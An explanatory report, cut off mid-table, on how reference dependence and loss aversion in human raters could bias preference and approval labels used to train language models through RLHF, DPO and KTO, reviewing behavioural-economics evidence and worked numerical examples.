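# Reference dependence and loss aversion in the human judgments that train language models

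## What are reference dependence and loss aversion, and where do human judgments enter training?

Reference dependence is the tendency to value an outcome by how far it falls above or below a reference point, not just by its level. A salary of $60,000 pleases someone who earned $50,000 last year and disappoints someone who earned $70,000. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a fall below the reference point more heavily than an equal rise above it. Both ideas are part of prospect theory, the account of choice under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, and both are now standard in behavioural economics.

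Reference dependence and loss aversion matter for AI because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human judgments. A person reads a model's output and says whether it is good, or which of two versions is better, and developers use many such answers to adjust the model. If the answers depend on what the person read a minute earlier, or on how the question was worded, some of that dependence can end up in the model.

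Researchers call the people who do this work annotators, labellers, assessors or raters. This report uses "rater" for all of them. A preference label is a rater's recorded answer to "which of these responses is better?" An approval is a rater's judgment of a single response, such as a thumbs-up or a score from 1 to 5.

### From the rater's screen to the trained model

The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward for each, according to a rule that a designer wrote in advance. Writing such a rule for "a helpful answer" is very hard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of inferring the goal from people's comparisons between behaviours to two 2011 papers. The method also has a practical advantage, which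 Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats as central: telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

In one example of a human judgment, a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. A language model already trained on human-written examples to follow instructions produces two responses. Response A has four short steps and a warning about hot water. Response B is longer and friendlier but leaves out the warning. The rater sees the question with both responses below it and picks A.

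Some forms also ask how strongly the rater prefers the chosen response. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. The developers reduced the answer to a binary signal before training on it. That signal records only a relative judgment, that the rater preferred A to B, so A would enter the dataset as the chosen response even if both responses were wrong about wool.

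Next comes the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers often start from the language model itself and add a layer that outputs the score, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain. To connect scores with labels they need an assumption about how people choose, and a popular one is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses, the chance that a rater prefers A is

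$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula puts the chance of "A over B" at $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so an unexpected label changes the scores more than an expected one.

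The formula has no term for the response the rater judged previously, the side of the screen where A appeared, or the wording of the question. It gives each response one score for a given prompt, regardless of which response it is compared with. If circumstances like these shift choices in a consistent direction, the fitting procedure can account for the shift only by changing the scores.

In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Without a constraint, the language model would start writing responses unlike the labelled ones the reward model learned from, and the scores for those responses would mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model, a fixed copy of the language model from before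 this stage. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also keeps the responses varied, so that the model doesn't produce only a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Their derivation starts from a known result: for any given reward, the best model under the penalty is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, this means that a model's own probabilities imply a reward. The reward of a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the new model makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry takes the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so that extra term cancels,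 and what remains is

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ stands for the probability that the model in training gives a response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the probability under the reference model. Training adjusts the language model directly until this formula fits the labels. At the start the two models are identical and every pair comes out at 50%. Once the new model has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the figure for the carpet question is about 53.5%. The saving in machinery is large, but the assumption about the rater is unchanged: DPO is still Bradley-Terry, with the reward written in another form.

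Approvals judge one response at a time, without comparing it to another. Many chat products, for example, show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down beside each response. A click records whether the response met some standard, but the user never says what that standard was. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, point out that such data are cheaper, faster to collect and more plentiful than preference pairs. Their training loss, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, uses good/bad labels in a formula modeled on prospect theory.

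Developers convert each kind of data into the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into one "desirable" and one "undesirable" example, so a decent response is labeled undesirable if it was paired with a better one. Lambert describes datasets whose makers collect scores for several responses to one prompt and then pair the top-scoring response with a random lower-scoring one. The difference between the two kinds of data matters for reference dependence and loss aversion because a rater who compares two responses has at least one standard of comparison on the screen. A rater who approves or disapproves of a single response has to use a standard from elsewhere, such as the previous task or general expectations of what a chatbot can do.

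### How much of this still rests on people in 2026

Human labels are now one of several sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model, rather than a human rater, compares the responses. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the judging model, as a prominent example. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code runs as it should. Developers can also build pairs that nobody judges. In Lambert's example, the chosen response answers a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, and the rejected response answers the same request without the rule about the letter.

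Automatic checks do not cover matters such as tone, tact or the usefulness of advice, so a person, or a language model in the person's place, still has to judge them. For such domains, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference labels and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. A rubric is a written list of criteria against which a judge scores a response. The leading companies say little about how much of this supervision they use. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that workers on data platforms help improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but it does not give the number of labels or their weight in training.

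Human judgments still enter training on a commercial scale. Lambert says that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models, and that a smaller contract for human preference data costs around $500,000, with the data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. He calls the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown as of 2026.

AI feedback also depends partly on human judgments. In the line of work that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the models that produced the synthetic labels had been fine-tuned on human feedback. A new model trained on those labels could therefore pick up habits that the labeling models had learned from human raters.

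### Gains, losses and the reference point

Prospect theory describes how people value outcomes with a function that has a kink in it. Write $z$ for the outcome and $z_0$ for the reference point, the level against which a person counts the outcome as a gain or a loss. Then

$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{a} & \text{if } z\ge z_0,\\[2pt] -\lambda\,(z_0-z)^{a} & \text{if } z<z_0.\end{cases}$$

The exponent $a$ sets how quickly additional gains or losses come to matter less. The coefficient $\lambda$ (lambda) measures loss aversion as the ratio of the weight on a loss to the weight on an equal gain, so a value of 1 means no loss aversion. The full theory also has a function for how people distort probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues omit it for language models because, they argue, people never see the full probability distribution of a model's outputs.

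Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the function separately for each participant and found a median $a$ of 0.88 and a median $\lambda$ of 2.25. With those numbers, a gain of 10 has a value of $10^{0.88}$, about 7.6, and a loss of 10 has a value of $-2.25 \times 10^{0.88}$, about −17.1. A gain of 20 has a value of about 14.0, less than twice the value of a gain of 10.

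Twenty-five graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford each received a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed them a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, next to seven sure sums, and they chose between the gamble and each sum. A second set of more closely spaced sums then narrowed down the amount at which they switched. In a few extra problems, the students weighed gains directly against losses. The median student needed a 50% chance of winning $202 to accept a 50% chance of losing $100.

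One comparison in the same data shows reference dependence particularly clearly. The students considered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, and the experimenters asked how large the prize would have to be to make up for raising the possible loss to $50. The median answer was $112, so students wanted to win $62 more in exchange for risking $30 more. The experimenters then added $70 to the fixed amounts, so that the original gamble paid either $50 or $120 and the worse outcome of the alternative was a gain of $20. Now that every outcome was a gain, students no longer asked for double compensation and wanted only $29 more in the better outcome to make up for $30 less in the worse one.

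Loss aversion requires a reference point, but people can judge outcomes against a reference point without being loss averse. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $a$ at 0.88, the function still changes curvature at $z_0$, and a person who followed it would value outcomes by their distance from that point without giving losses extra weight. Evidence that ratings shift with the point of comparison therefore does not by itself show loss aversion. Later researchers dispute the size of the 2.25 figure, and the task behind it, in which students priced gambles, differs from a rater's task of reading two paragraphs about a carpet.

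The reference point is different from the reference model in the DPO formula. A reference point is a level in a person's mind, and it can move from one task to the next. The reference model is a frozen copy of a language model, used as a baseline for measuring how far training has changed the new one. Raters do not consult it and do not need to know that it exists. The two terms are easy to confuse, especially because Ethayarajh and colleagues use both in a single definition.

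### Anchors, frames and order

Several other effects can change a judgment while the thing being judged stays the same. An anchor is a value or item that shifts the judgments people make after seeing it. For example, a rater who sees an automatic score of 8 out of 10 beside a response may give the response a 7, when they would have given it a 5 without seeing the score.

A framing effect is a different judgment of the same content when only its description changes. The classic demonstration asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read the statistics as survival, others as mortality:

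| Outcomes per 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Survival wording | 90 live through the operation and recovery; 68 are alive after one year, 34 after five | All live through treatment; 77 are alive after one year, 22 after five |
| Mortality wording | 10 die in the operation or recovery; 32 are dead after one year, 66 after five | None die in treatment; 23 are dead after one year, 78 after five |

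The two rows hold identical facts, but *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18% of respondents favoured radiation under the survival wording and 44% under the mortality wording. Tversky and Kahneman explain that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. The original study, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil and colleagues, 1982), put the question to 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians, and the wording affected all three groups. Medical training did not protect against the effect, which matters when a developer hires experts as raters. A reviewer who reads that a response "gets nine of its ten facts right" may approve it more readily than one who reads that it "gets one of its ten facts wrong".

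An order effect is a change in judgment caused by where the candidates appear. For example, a rater might pick carpet response A when it is on the left but switch to B when the two are swapped.

Assimilation is a shift in a rater's judgment towards what they saw before. For example, a middling response that would otherwise get a 3 gets a 4 after an excellent one. Contrast is a shift away from what they saw before, so the same middling response gets a 2.

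If a rater uses the previous response as the reference point, an excellent response makes the next one look like a loss. This kind of reference dependence therefore predicts contrast, where ratings move away from the previous score. Ratings that drift towards the previous score suggest a different mechanism, although in both cases an earlier response has affected a judgment that was supposed to concern only the present one.

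## How strong is the behavioural evidence, and does it carry over to rating text?

Almost everything researchers know about loss aversion comes from experiments with money, and those experiments agree less than the familiar estimate of λ = 2.25 suggests. Estimates vary with the size of the sums, the other gambles a participant has seen, and the method used to calculate λ from the participant's answers. Raters judge text rather than gambles, so the reasons the estimates differ matter more here than their average.

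### How researchers measure lambda

A person reveals loss aversion only by setting a gain against a loss. In a choice between gambles that can only lose money, λ multiplies every outcome and cancels out. Experimenters therefore use mixed gambles, typically a coin toss that pays $x$ on one side and costs $y$ on the other, and look for the amounts at which a person is indifferent between playing and not playing. At that point the two sides balance. With the value function given earlier, and assuming that people give the two sides of the coin equal weight,

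$$x^{a}=\lambda\,y^{a}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\left(\frac{x}{y}\right)^{a}.$$

Tversky and Kahneman's median student wanted a possible gain of $202 to accept a possible loss of $100. The formula then gives a λ of 2.02 if value is proportional to money ($a$ = 1), and about 1.86 with the researchers' exponent of 0.88. Their published 2.25 came from fitting the whole theory to all the answers, including the certainty equivalents, which are the sure sums that a student found as good as a gamble. Certainty equivalents for gambles with only gains or only losses determine the curvature of the value function and the distortion of probabilities, and the mixed gambles then determine λ.

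Many later studies use a quicker method, a list of gambles. In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) offered 360 European car buyers a series of coin tosses that all paid €6 on a win and cost between €2 and €7 on a loss. They calculated λ by dividing 6 by the smallest loss a person refused, so someone who would risk €2 but not €3 got a λ of 2. This method can produce only a few values of λ, which depend on the losses listed.

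### Why one average is 1.96 and another 1.31

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combines 607 estimates from 150 articles and reports a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. That interval excludes both 1 and 2.25. *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) reports an estimate of 1.31.

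The two teams averaged different sets of estimates. Brown and colleagues took λ as each article reported it, from laboratory gambles, field experiments, surveys and television game shows. Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments on mixed gambles for which they could get the raw data, and refitted the same version of prospect theory to each dataset. This gave them 19 estimates from 17 articles. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) report in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* that only six of the 19 showed statistically significant loss aversion.

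Averaging ratios also tends to push the result upwards. Zeif and Yechiam give the example of one person who weighs losses twice as much as gains and another who does the reverse. Their λs are 2 and 0.5, so the mean is 1.25, although the two leanings are equal and opposite. In an earlier version of the meta-analysis, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) had 85 cases with both a mean and a median across participants. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Their statistical model reduces the influence of extreme values by giving less weight to imprecise estimates, but the median of all the raw estimates was still only 1.69.

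We can't infer much from either average about a new kind of task. The features of study design that Brown and colleagues recorded explained about 14% of the variation between estimates, and 154 of their 185 studies used money as the reward. They also summarise an earlier meta-analysis by Neumann and Böckenholt, which is a little closer to a rater's work because it covered choices between consumer brands rather than gambles. Neumann and Böckenholt estimated λ at 1.49, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between studies.

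### The dispute over small stakes

In prospect theory, the loss-aversion coefficient λ is the same at every scale, so even a $5 loss should carry extra weight. Critics reply that the evidence for loss aversion at small stakes is poor, and that aversion to large losses can be explained without a special theory.

Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the literature and concluded that, on balance, losses have no more impact than gains. Gal made the same case in Scientific American, in *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*. People do not rate the pain of losing $10 as more intense than the pleasure of gaining $10, he writes, and price rises do not affect shoppers more than price cuts. He grants that losing $10,000 may matter more than winning it, but argues that this is rational if the loss costs someone their home and the win pays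 for a holiday. Yechiam's review *Acceptable losses* also finds, in early studies of how people value money, that people overweight very large losses but often not smaller ones. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, welcomed Gal and Rucker's overall message but called their conclusion overstated.

Mrkva and colleagues tried to answer these critics with a much larger and more varied sample of 17,720 people. Besides the car buyers, they used four surveys of American households. Three of the surveys asked whether respondents would take an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100, and only a quarter would risk $50. The fourth used a prize of $20, and 14% would risk $15. The median λ was 2.0 in every survey. Critics had suggested that students refuse such gambles because the sums are large for them, so Mrkva and colleagues looked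 separately at more than 3,000 millionaires. Only 21% of the millionaires would risk $15 to win $20, and their median λ was also 2. The car buyers gave weaker support. With a €6 prize, their mean λ was 1.12, and 52% refused to risk €5.

Zeif and Yechiam suspected that the list method biased the result. In the $100 survey, no loss was larger than the gain, and λ is the gain divided by the loss, so even random answers would give an average λ of about 3.5. The losses also rose in order, which may encourage people to treat the list as an exam question with one best answer. Zeif and Yechiam replicated the result with the original lists, where only 23% of their online participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. When they spread the losses evenly around the gain, from $4 to $8, and shuffled the order, 51% accepted the same bet.

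In further experiments with balanced lists they varied the sums:

| Even chance of winning or losing | Share who took the bet |
|---|---|
| $10 | 64% |
| $20 | 50% |
| $40 | 35% |
| $100 (separate experiment) | 34% |

Mean λ was 1.16 in the $40 experiment and 1.54 across the experiments with sums of about $100. These bets were hypothetical. When Zeif and Yechiam ran one of the $6 gambles for real money, 69% of participants took the even bet. However, any loss came out of $8 that the experimenters had just given them, which probably made losing easier to bear.

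Researchers still disagree about loss aversion at small stakes. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) defend the original theory in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, using a method that separates λ from curvature and probability weighting. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman et al. found evidence against it when they offered a representative sample of 1,000 people an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $12. Sixty percent chose the bet over nothing, although it loses money on average. The format of the task can therefore move the typical answer at small stakes from clear loss aversion to none.

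### Changing lambda by changing the other gambles

Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, went further and tried to produce loss aversion at will. They used a theory called decision by sampling, which holds that people judge an amount by its rank among similar amounts they remember. If the remembered gains are $5, $10, $20, $25 and $50, a gain of $12 is larger than two of the five, so it feels two-fifths of the way up. In a well-known earlier experiment, gains had gone up to $40 but losses only up to $20, so a $10 loss was halfway up its range, as was a $20 gain. The theory predicts a λ of 2 from these unequal ranges alone, and the earlier experiment had found 1.93.

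Walasek and Stewart asked online workers to accept or reject 64 hypothetical coin tosses. Each person's tosses used one of four combinations of gain and loss ranges. They estimated how strongly each person's answers responded to gains and to losses, allowing for a general tendency to accept or reject. The second experiment repeated the first with new people.

| Largest gain | Largest loss | Median λ, first experiment | Median λ, second experiment |
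|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | 1.79 | 1.59 |
| $20 | $20 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| $40 | $40 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| $20 | $40 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A laboratory version with real payments gave a similar pattern, except that some loss aversion remained (1.23) when both ranges went up to $40.

André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, found that the λs did not measure the same thing, because each group had judged different gambles. When they analysed only the gambles that all groups had seen, the differences in λ disappeared. Walasek and Stewart conceded this in their reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, but pointed out that, in the same data, people's willingness to accept those shared gambles still differed greatly between groups, in the direction that decision by sampling predicts. More people accepted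 the same gamble, with a $10 gain and a $10 loss, when they had seen large losses and small gains elsewhere in the session.

The reply also casts doubt on λ as a personal trait. It randomly splits each participant's choices in a large existing set of risky choices into two halves and compares the λ from each. A person who ranked among the most loss averse on one half could rank among the least on the other.

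The exchange weakened the claim about λ but not the claim about context, which is more relevant to raters. The online workers owned none of the money and earned a flat 50 cents however they answered, which is similar to a rater's position, yet the items they had already seen still changed how they judged an identical item.

### The gap between buying and selling prices

Evidence that doesn't involve gambles also supports loss aversion. People usually ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. This is called the endowment effect, and the standard explanation is that a seller counts the object as a loss. Mrkva and colleagues gave their car buyers a metal model car, asked them for both a selling price and a buying price, and divided the first by the second. Only 4% of people had a ratio below 1, and those with high ratios also tended to refuse the €6 gambles (a correlation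 of 0.55).

In a widely cited 2005 critique, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued that the gap between selling and buying prices can come from the experimental procedure. Participants may not understand how the experiment sets the price, and may bargain out of habit, asking for more as sellers and offering less as buyers. When Plott and Zeiler explained the pricing rule, gave people paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, the gap for coffee mugs disappeared.

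Zeif and Yechiam found a gap between selling and buying prices in a group that showed no loss aversion when betting. Participants wanted 4.28 experimental dollars to sell a lottery ticket and would pay only 2.47 to buy it, yet 52% of them accepted an even bet of $6. The correlation between the price gap and betting behaviour was 0.17. A gap between selling and buying prices is therefore weak evidence for a general loss-aversion coefficient, λ. Raters also differ from people selling a ticket because they don't own or give up the responses they compare.

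### Preferences that depend on how one asks

The experiments on elicitation, the way an experimenter gets a person to express a preference, don't require ownership or losses. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people can prefer one gamble when they choose and another when they set prices. For example, a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 are worth the same on average. Many people choose the first because they will probably win something, but name a higher price for the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people setting a price start from the size of the prize and adjust downwards too little. If each person had one fixed value for each gamble and used it to answer both questions, the two answers would agree.

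Christopher Hsee found another kind of reversal in 1996, between joint evaluation, in which people see two options side by side, and separate evaluation, in which they see only one. He asked for the price people would pay for a second-hand music dictionary:

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |
| Seen separately | $24 | $20 |

Hsee's explanation was that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When people see both books, they can compare the number of entries, and the difference outweighs the torn cover. Model responses plausibly have attributes of both kinds. Raters can easily spot a spelling mistake in a single response, but they may notice a missing warning about hot water only when they see another response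 that includes it. A later section examines how far ratings and rankings of model responses diverge.

In 1995, Slovic concluded more broadly that people often construct a preference while answering a question, from whatever considerations it brings to mind, instead of recalling one they already had. Mrkva and colleagues report evidence that fits this view. Car buyers who said they knew a great deal about fuel economy showed a smaller gap between selling and buying prices for that attribute, but their gaps for comfort and safety were nearly as large as other buyers'. General intelligence or skill with numbers would not produce such a specific pattern. However, the data are correlational and rely on self-reported knowledge.

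Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the idea to the people who label model outputs. They distinguish a constructed preference, which carries some information about what a person cares about, from a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no opinion. They accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences, and expect most trouble with tone, harm, political neutrality and other matters of value. Removing the least consistent raters from two datasets reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. That is a large effect, but it doesn't establish that the remaining raters were right, and raters may be inconsistent because they rushed as well as because they were constructing their preferences.

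### Expectations as the reference point

This evidence does not settle which level a person uses as the reference point, because most experiments assume one. Of 522 estimates that Brown and colleagues classified, 394 used zero as the reference point, 60 used the status quo, and 18 used the participant's expectations.

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin made expectations central in a 2006 theory. In their account an outcome $x$ has an ordinary value $m(x)$, to which the person adds a feeling of gain or loss relative to the expected outcome $r$:

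$$u(x\mid r)=m(x)+\mu\big(m(x)-m(r)\big).$$

The function $\mu$ is steeper for losses than for gains. Suppose a person receives $10, money is valued at face value, each dollar above expectations adds 1 and each dollar below subtracts 2. If the person expected nothing, the total is 10 + 10 = 20. If they were sure of getting $20, it is 10 − 20 = −10. If they thought $0 and $20 were equally likely, then under the theory the gain relative to $0 and the loss relative to $20 each count half, so the total is 10 + 5 − 10 = 5.

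Kőszegi and Rabin also require expectations to be realistic, meaning that people foresee their own behaviour. A shopper who fully intends to buy a pair of shoes will feel a loss if she goes home without them, but won't feel the price as a loss because she planned to pay it. Without this restriction, the theory could be made to fit any behaviour by choosing a convenient $r$.

The theory is appealing for explaining raters' judgments because it relies on expectations, which people can have without owning anything. A rater who expects a good answer from a chatbot can find a mediocre one disappointing without having had anything to lose. But the theory is difficult to apply because nobody records what the rater expected. Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, add that people may use several reference points at once. For a rater, these might include the other response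 on the screen, the last task and the written guidelines.

### What a rater has to lose

Reference dependence carries over fairly well to rating text. Hsee found that context shifted people's judgments of dictionaries, and other experiments found that it shifted their acceptance of identical coin tosses. In both cases, context changed what the item meant to the people judging it, and it can change the meaning of text at least as much. We can't infer the size of the effect in raters from the money experiments.

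The case for loss aversion is much weaker. An ordinary preference label contains no mixed gamble, so nobody can calculate λ from it without assuming where the rater's reference point lies and how quality translates into value. A rater's score may also be more like a report of feeling than a choice. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, note that people show less loss aversion in reported feelings than in choices. They add that people had rated gains and losses about equally in the gambling task that their study adapted.

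Raters also judge on behalf of the user who will read the response. According to Lund University's summary of a 2015 study by Andersson, Holm, Tyran and Wengström, people who decided for others were less loss averse than those who decided only for themselves.

However, loss aversion may not require a real stake. Zeif and Yechiam's participants showed it at $100 although nobody stood to lose $100, so an imagined loss can be enough if it is large. A rater who reads a wrong drug dose in a response may picture a patient taking it, and lower the rating far more than an equally large improvement would have raised it. That could be loss aversion, but Gal's argument about the $10,000 applies here too. The wrong dose can do more harm than a slightly better answer can do good, so a heavy penalty may be correct.

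Raters can also face a different kind of loss, the loss of paid work. If a platform drops people whose labels disagree too often with the majority, each unusual label puts future work at risk. A loss-averse rater would then have an extra reason to choose the label they expect others to choose, even when their own opinion of the two responses is stable, because this loss depends on the label and not on the quality of the response.

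## What would a shifting reference point do to a training label?

Nobody has shown that raters are loss averse, but we can work out how loss aversion would affect their labels. The calculations below use the value function given earlier with $a=1$, which makes value linear on each side of the reference point, and Tversky and Kahneman's $\lambda$ of 2.25. A response of quality $q$ judged against a reference point $r$ then has a perceived value $v$ of $q-r$ if $q$ is at or above $r$, and $-2.25\,(r-q)$ if $q$ is below $r$.

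Raters are not perfectly consistent, so the calculations add logistic noise, as the Bradley-Terry model does. A rater approves a single response with probability $\sigma(v)$ and picks A over B with probability $\sigma(v_A-v_B)$. The units of quality are arbitrary, so the percentages show the direction and rough size of an effect but don't forecast what a real platform would find.

### One response on its own

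A rater who has just read several useless answers might have a reference point of 0. A response of quality 0.5 is then a gain of 0.5, and its chance of approval is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62. If an excellent answer has raised the reference point to 1, the same response is a loss of 0.5. Its perceived value is $-2.25\times0.5=-1.125$, and its chance of approval falls to about 0.25, so most raters would now give a thumbs-down to the text that most would have approved before.

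About two thirds of that fall would happen without loss aversion. With $\lambda$ at 1, the second figure is 0.38 solely because the standard went up.

Approval falls less if raters also care about quality for its own sake, as they do in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory. In *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Blow and Crawford (2026) write that theory as a weighted average of ordinary value and gain-loss value. With equal weights, approval drops from 0.62 to 0.42.

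### Two responses on one scale

Suppose a rater compares two responses that differ by 1 on a single quality scale, using the same reference point for both. If both are gains, the perceived difference is 1 and the better response wins 73% of the time. If both are losses, the perceived difference is 2.25 and the better response wins about 90% of the time. If the reference point is halfway between them, the better response wins 84% of the time.

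The better response remains more likely to be chosen in every case, because $v$ always rises with quality. Without loss aversion, even the percentages don't change, because the reference point cancels out in $(q_A-r)-(q_B-r)=q_A-q_B$. Comparing two responses on the same scale therefore partly protects the label from shifts in the reference point in a way that approving a single response does not.

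### Accuracy against warmth

Real responses differ in more than one way. Suppose raters judge accuracy and warmth separately, each against its own reference point, and add the results. Response A scores 4 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and response B scores 2 for accuracy and 4 for warmth. The responses tie when both reference points are zero, so each wins half the time.

Suppose the previous response resembled A, so that the reference point is (4, 2). A is neither a gain nor a loss, so its total is 0. B gains 2 in warmth and loses 2 in accuracy, for a total of $2-2.25\times2=-2.5$. The rater picks B with probability $\sigma(-2.5)$, about 8%. If the previous response resembled B, A's total would be −2.5 and B's would be 0, and the rater would pick B about 92% of the time.

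A rater choosing between two responses favours the one more like the last response they saw, because choosing the other means giving something up. When the rater rates responses one at a time, the same reference point produces contrast. The same psychology could therefore push ratings away from the previous item and choices towards it, which makes it harder to recognise from the direction of the effect.

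The preference appears only when at least one candidate is better than the previous response in one respect and worse in another. If the previous response scored 5 on both attributes, A and B both involve only losses, so they tie again.

These calculations all depend on $\lambda$, and estimates of it differ. The table shows the results with no loss aversion, with the two meta-analytic averages of 1.31 and 1.96, and with 2.25.

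| $\lambda$ | Approval of a response of 0.5 when the reference point is 1 | Better of two responses wins, both losses | B beats A after a response like A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 73% | 50% |
| 1.31 | 34% | 79% | 35% |
| 1.96 | 27% | 88% | 13% |
| 2.25 | 25% | 90% | 8% |

A shift in the reference point changes approvals whatever $\lambda$ is, but in these examples it changes preference labels only if raters are loss averse. (With $a$ below 1, the curvature of the value function would let the reference point affect pairs a little even at $\lambda=1$.) The case for reference dependence in raters is stronger than the case for loss aversion, so thumbs-up data seem more vulnerable to these shifts. The next concern is pairs that trade one virtue against another, which include many of the judgments that developers still need people to make.

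### What the reward model learns

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as information that affects the labels but isn't an input to the model fitted to them. Its examples include who the annotator is and the day of the week. A reference point also fits the definition.

Suppose that 70% of the comparisons between A and B follow a response like A and 30% follow one like B. B then wins $0.7\times0.076+0.3\times0.924$ of the time, or 33%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this win rate gives A a score 0.71 higher than B's. Raters with no reference point who thought A was better by 0.71 would produce the same win rate. The reward model therefore learns perceived value, and the labels alone don't determine how much of that value is quality.

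*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a general version of this. In its model, the log odds of a choice equal the true difference in quality multiplied by the rater's attention, plus a "default" unrelated to quality. For any qualities assigned to the responses, even absurd ones, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice rates exactly. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind won't help recover the true qualities, because every such explanation fits the labels equally well.

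A good fit doesn't show that the labels are free of bias, either. If the default gives each response a fixed bonus, for example because raters like a familiar format, the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly and includes the bonus in the score. Other defaults produce cycles, in which the margins between A and B, B and C, and C and A don't sum to zero. Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two language models. Cycles made up 4.2% of the weighted squared log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. That difference is large enough to reject the hypothesis that a single score per model explains the votes. But the misfit was small, and pooling many voters and prompts could cause it without any bias in attention.

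Even on a single scale, comparing responses in pairs does not fully protect labels from a shifting reference point. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with unlimited labels and randomly drawn pairs, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a real reward model sees only a sparse sample of comparisons and must generalise across prompts, so this result describes an ideal limit. Suppose responses X, Y and Z have qualities of 1.2, 1 and 0. Raters compare X with Y and X with Z when their reference point is low, but always compare Y with Z after seeing something excellent.

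| Pair | Reference point | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | below both | 55% |
| X against Z | at or below both | 77% |
| Y against Z | above both | 90% |

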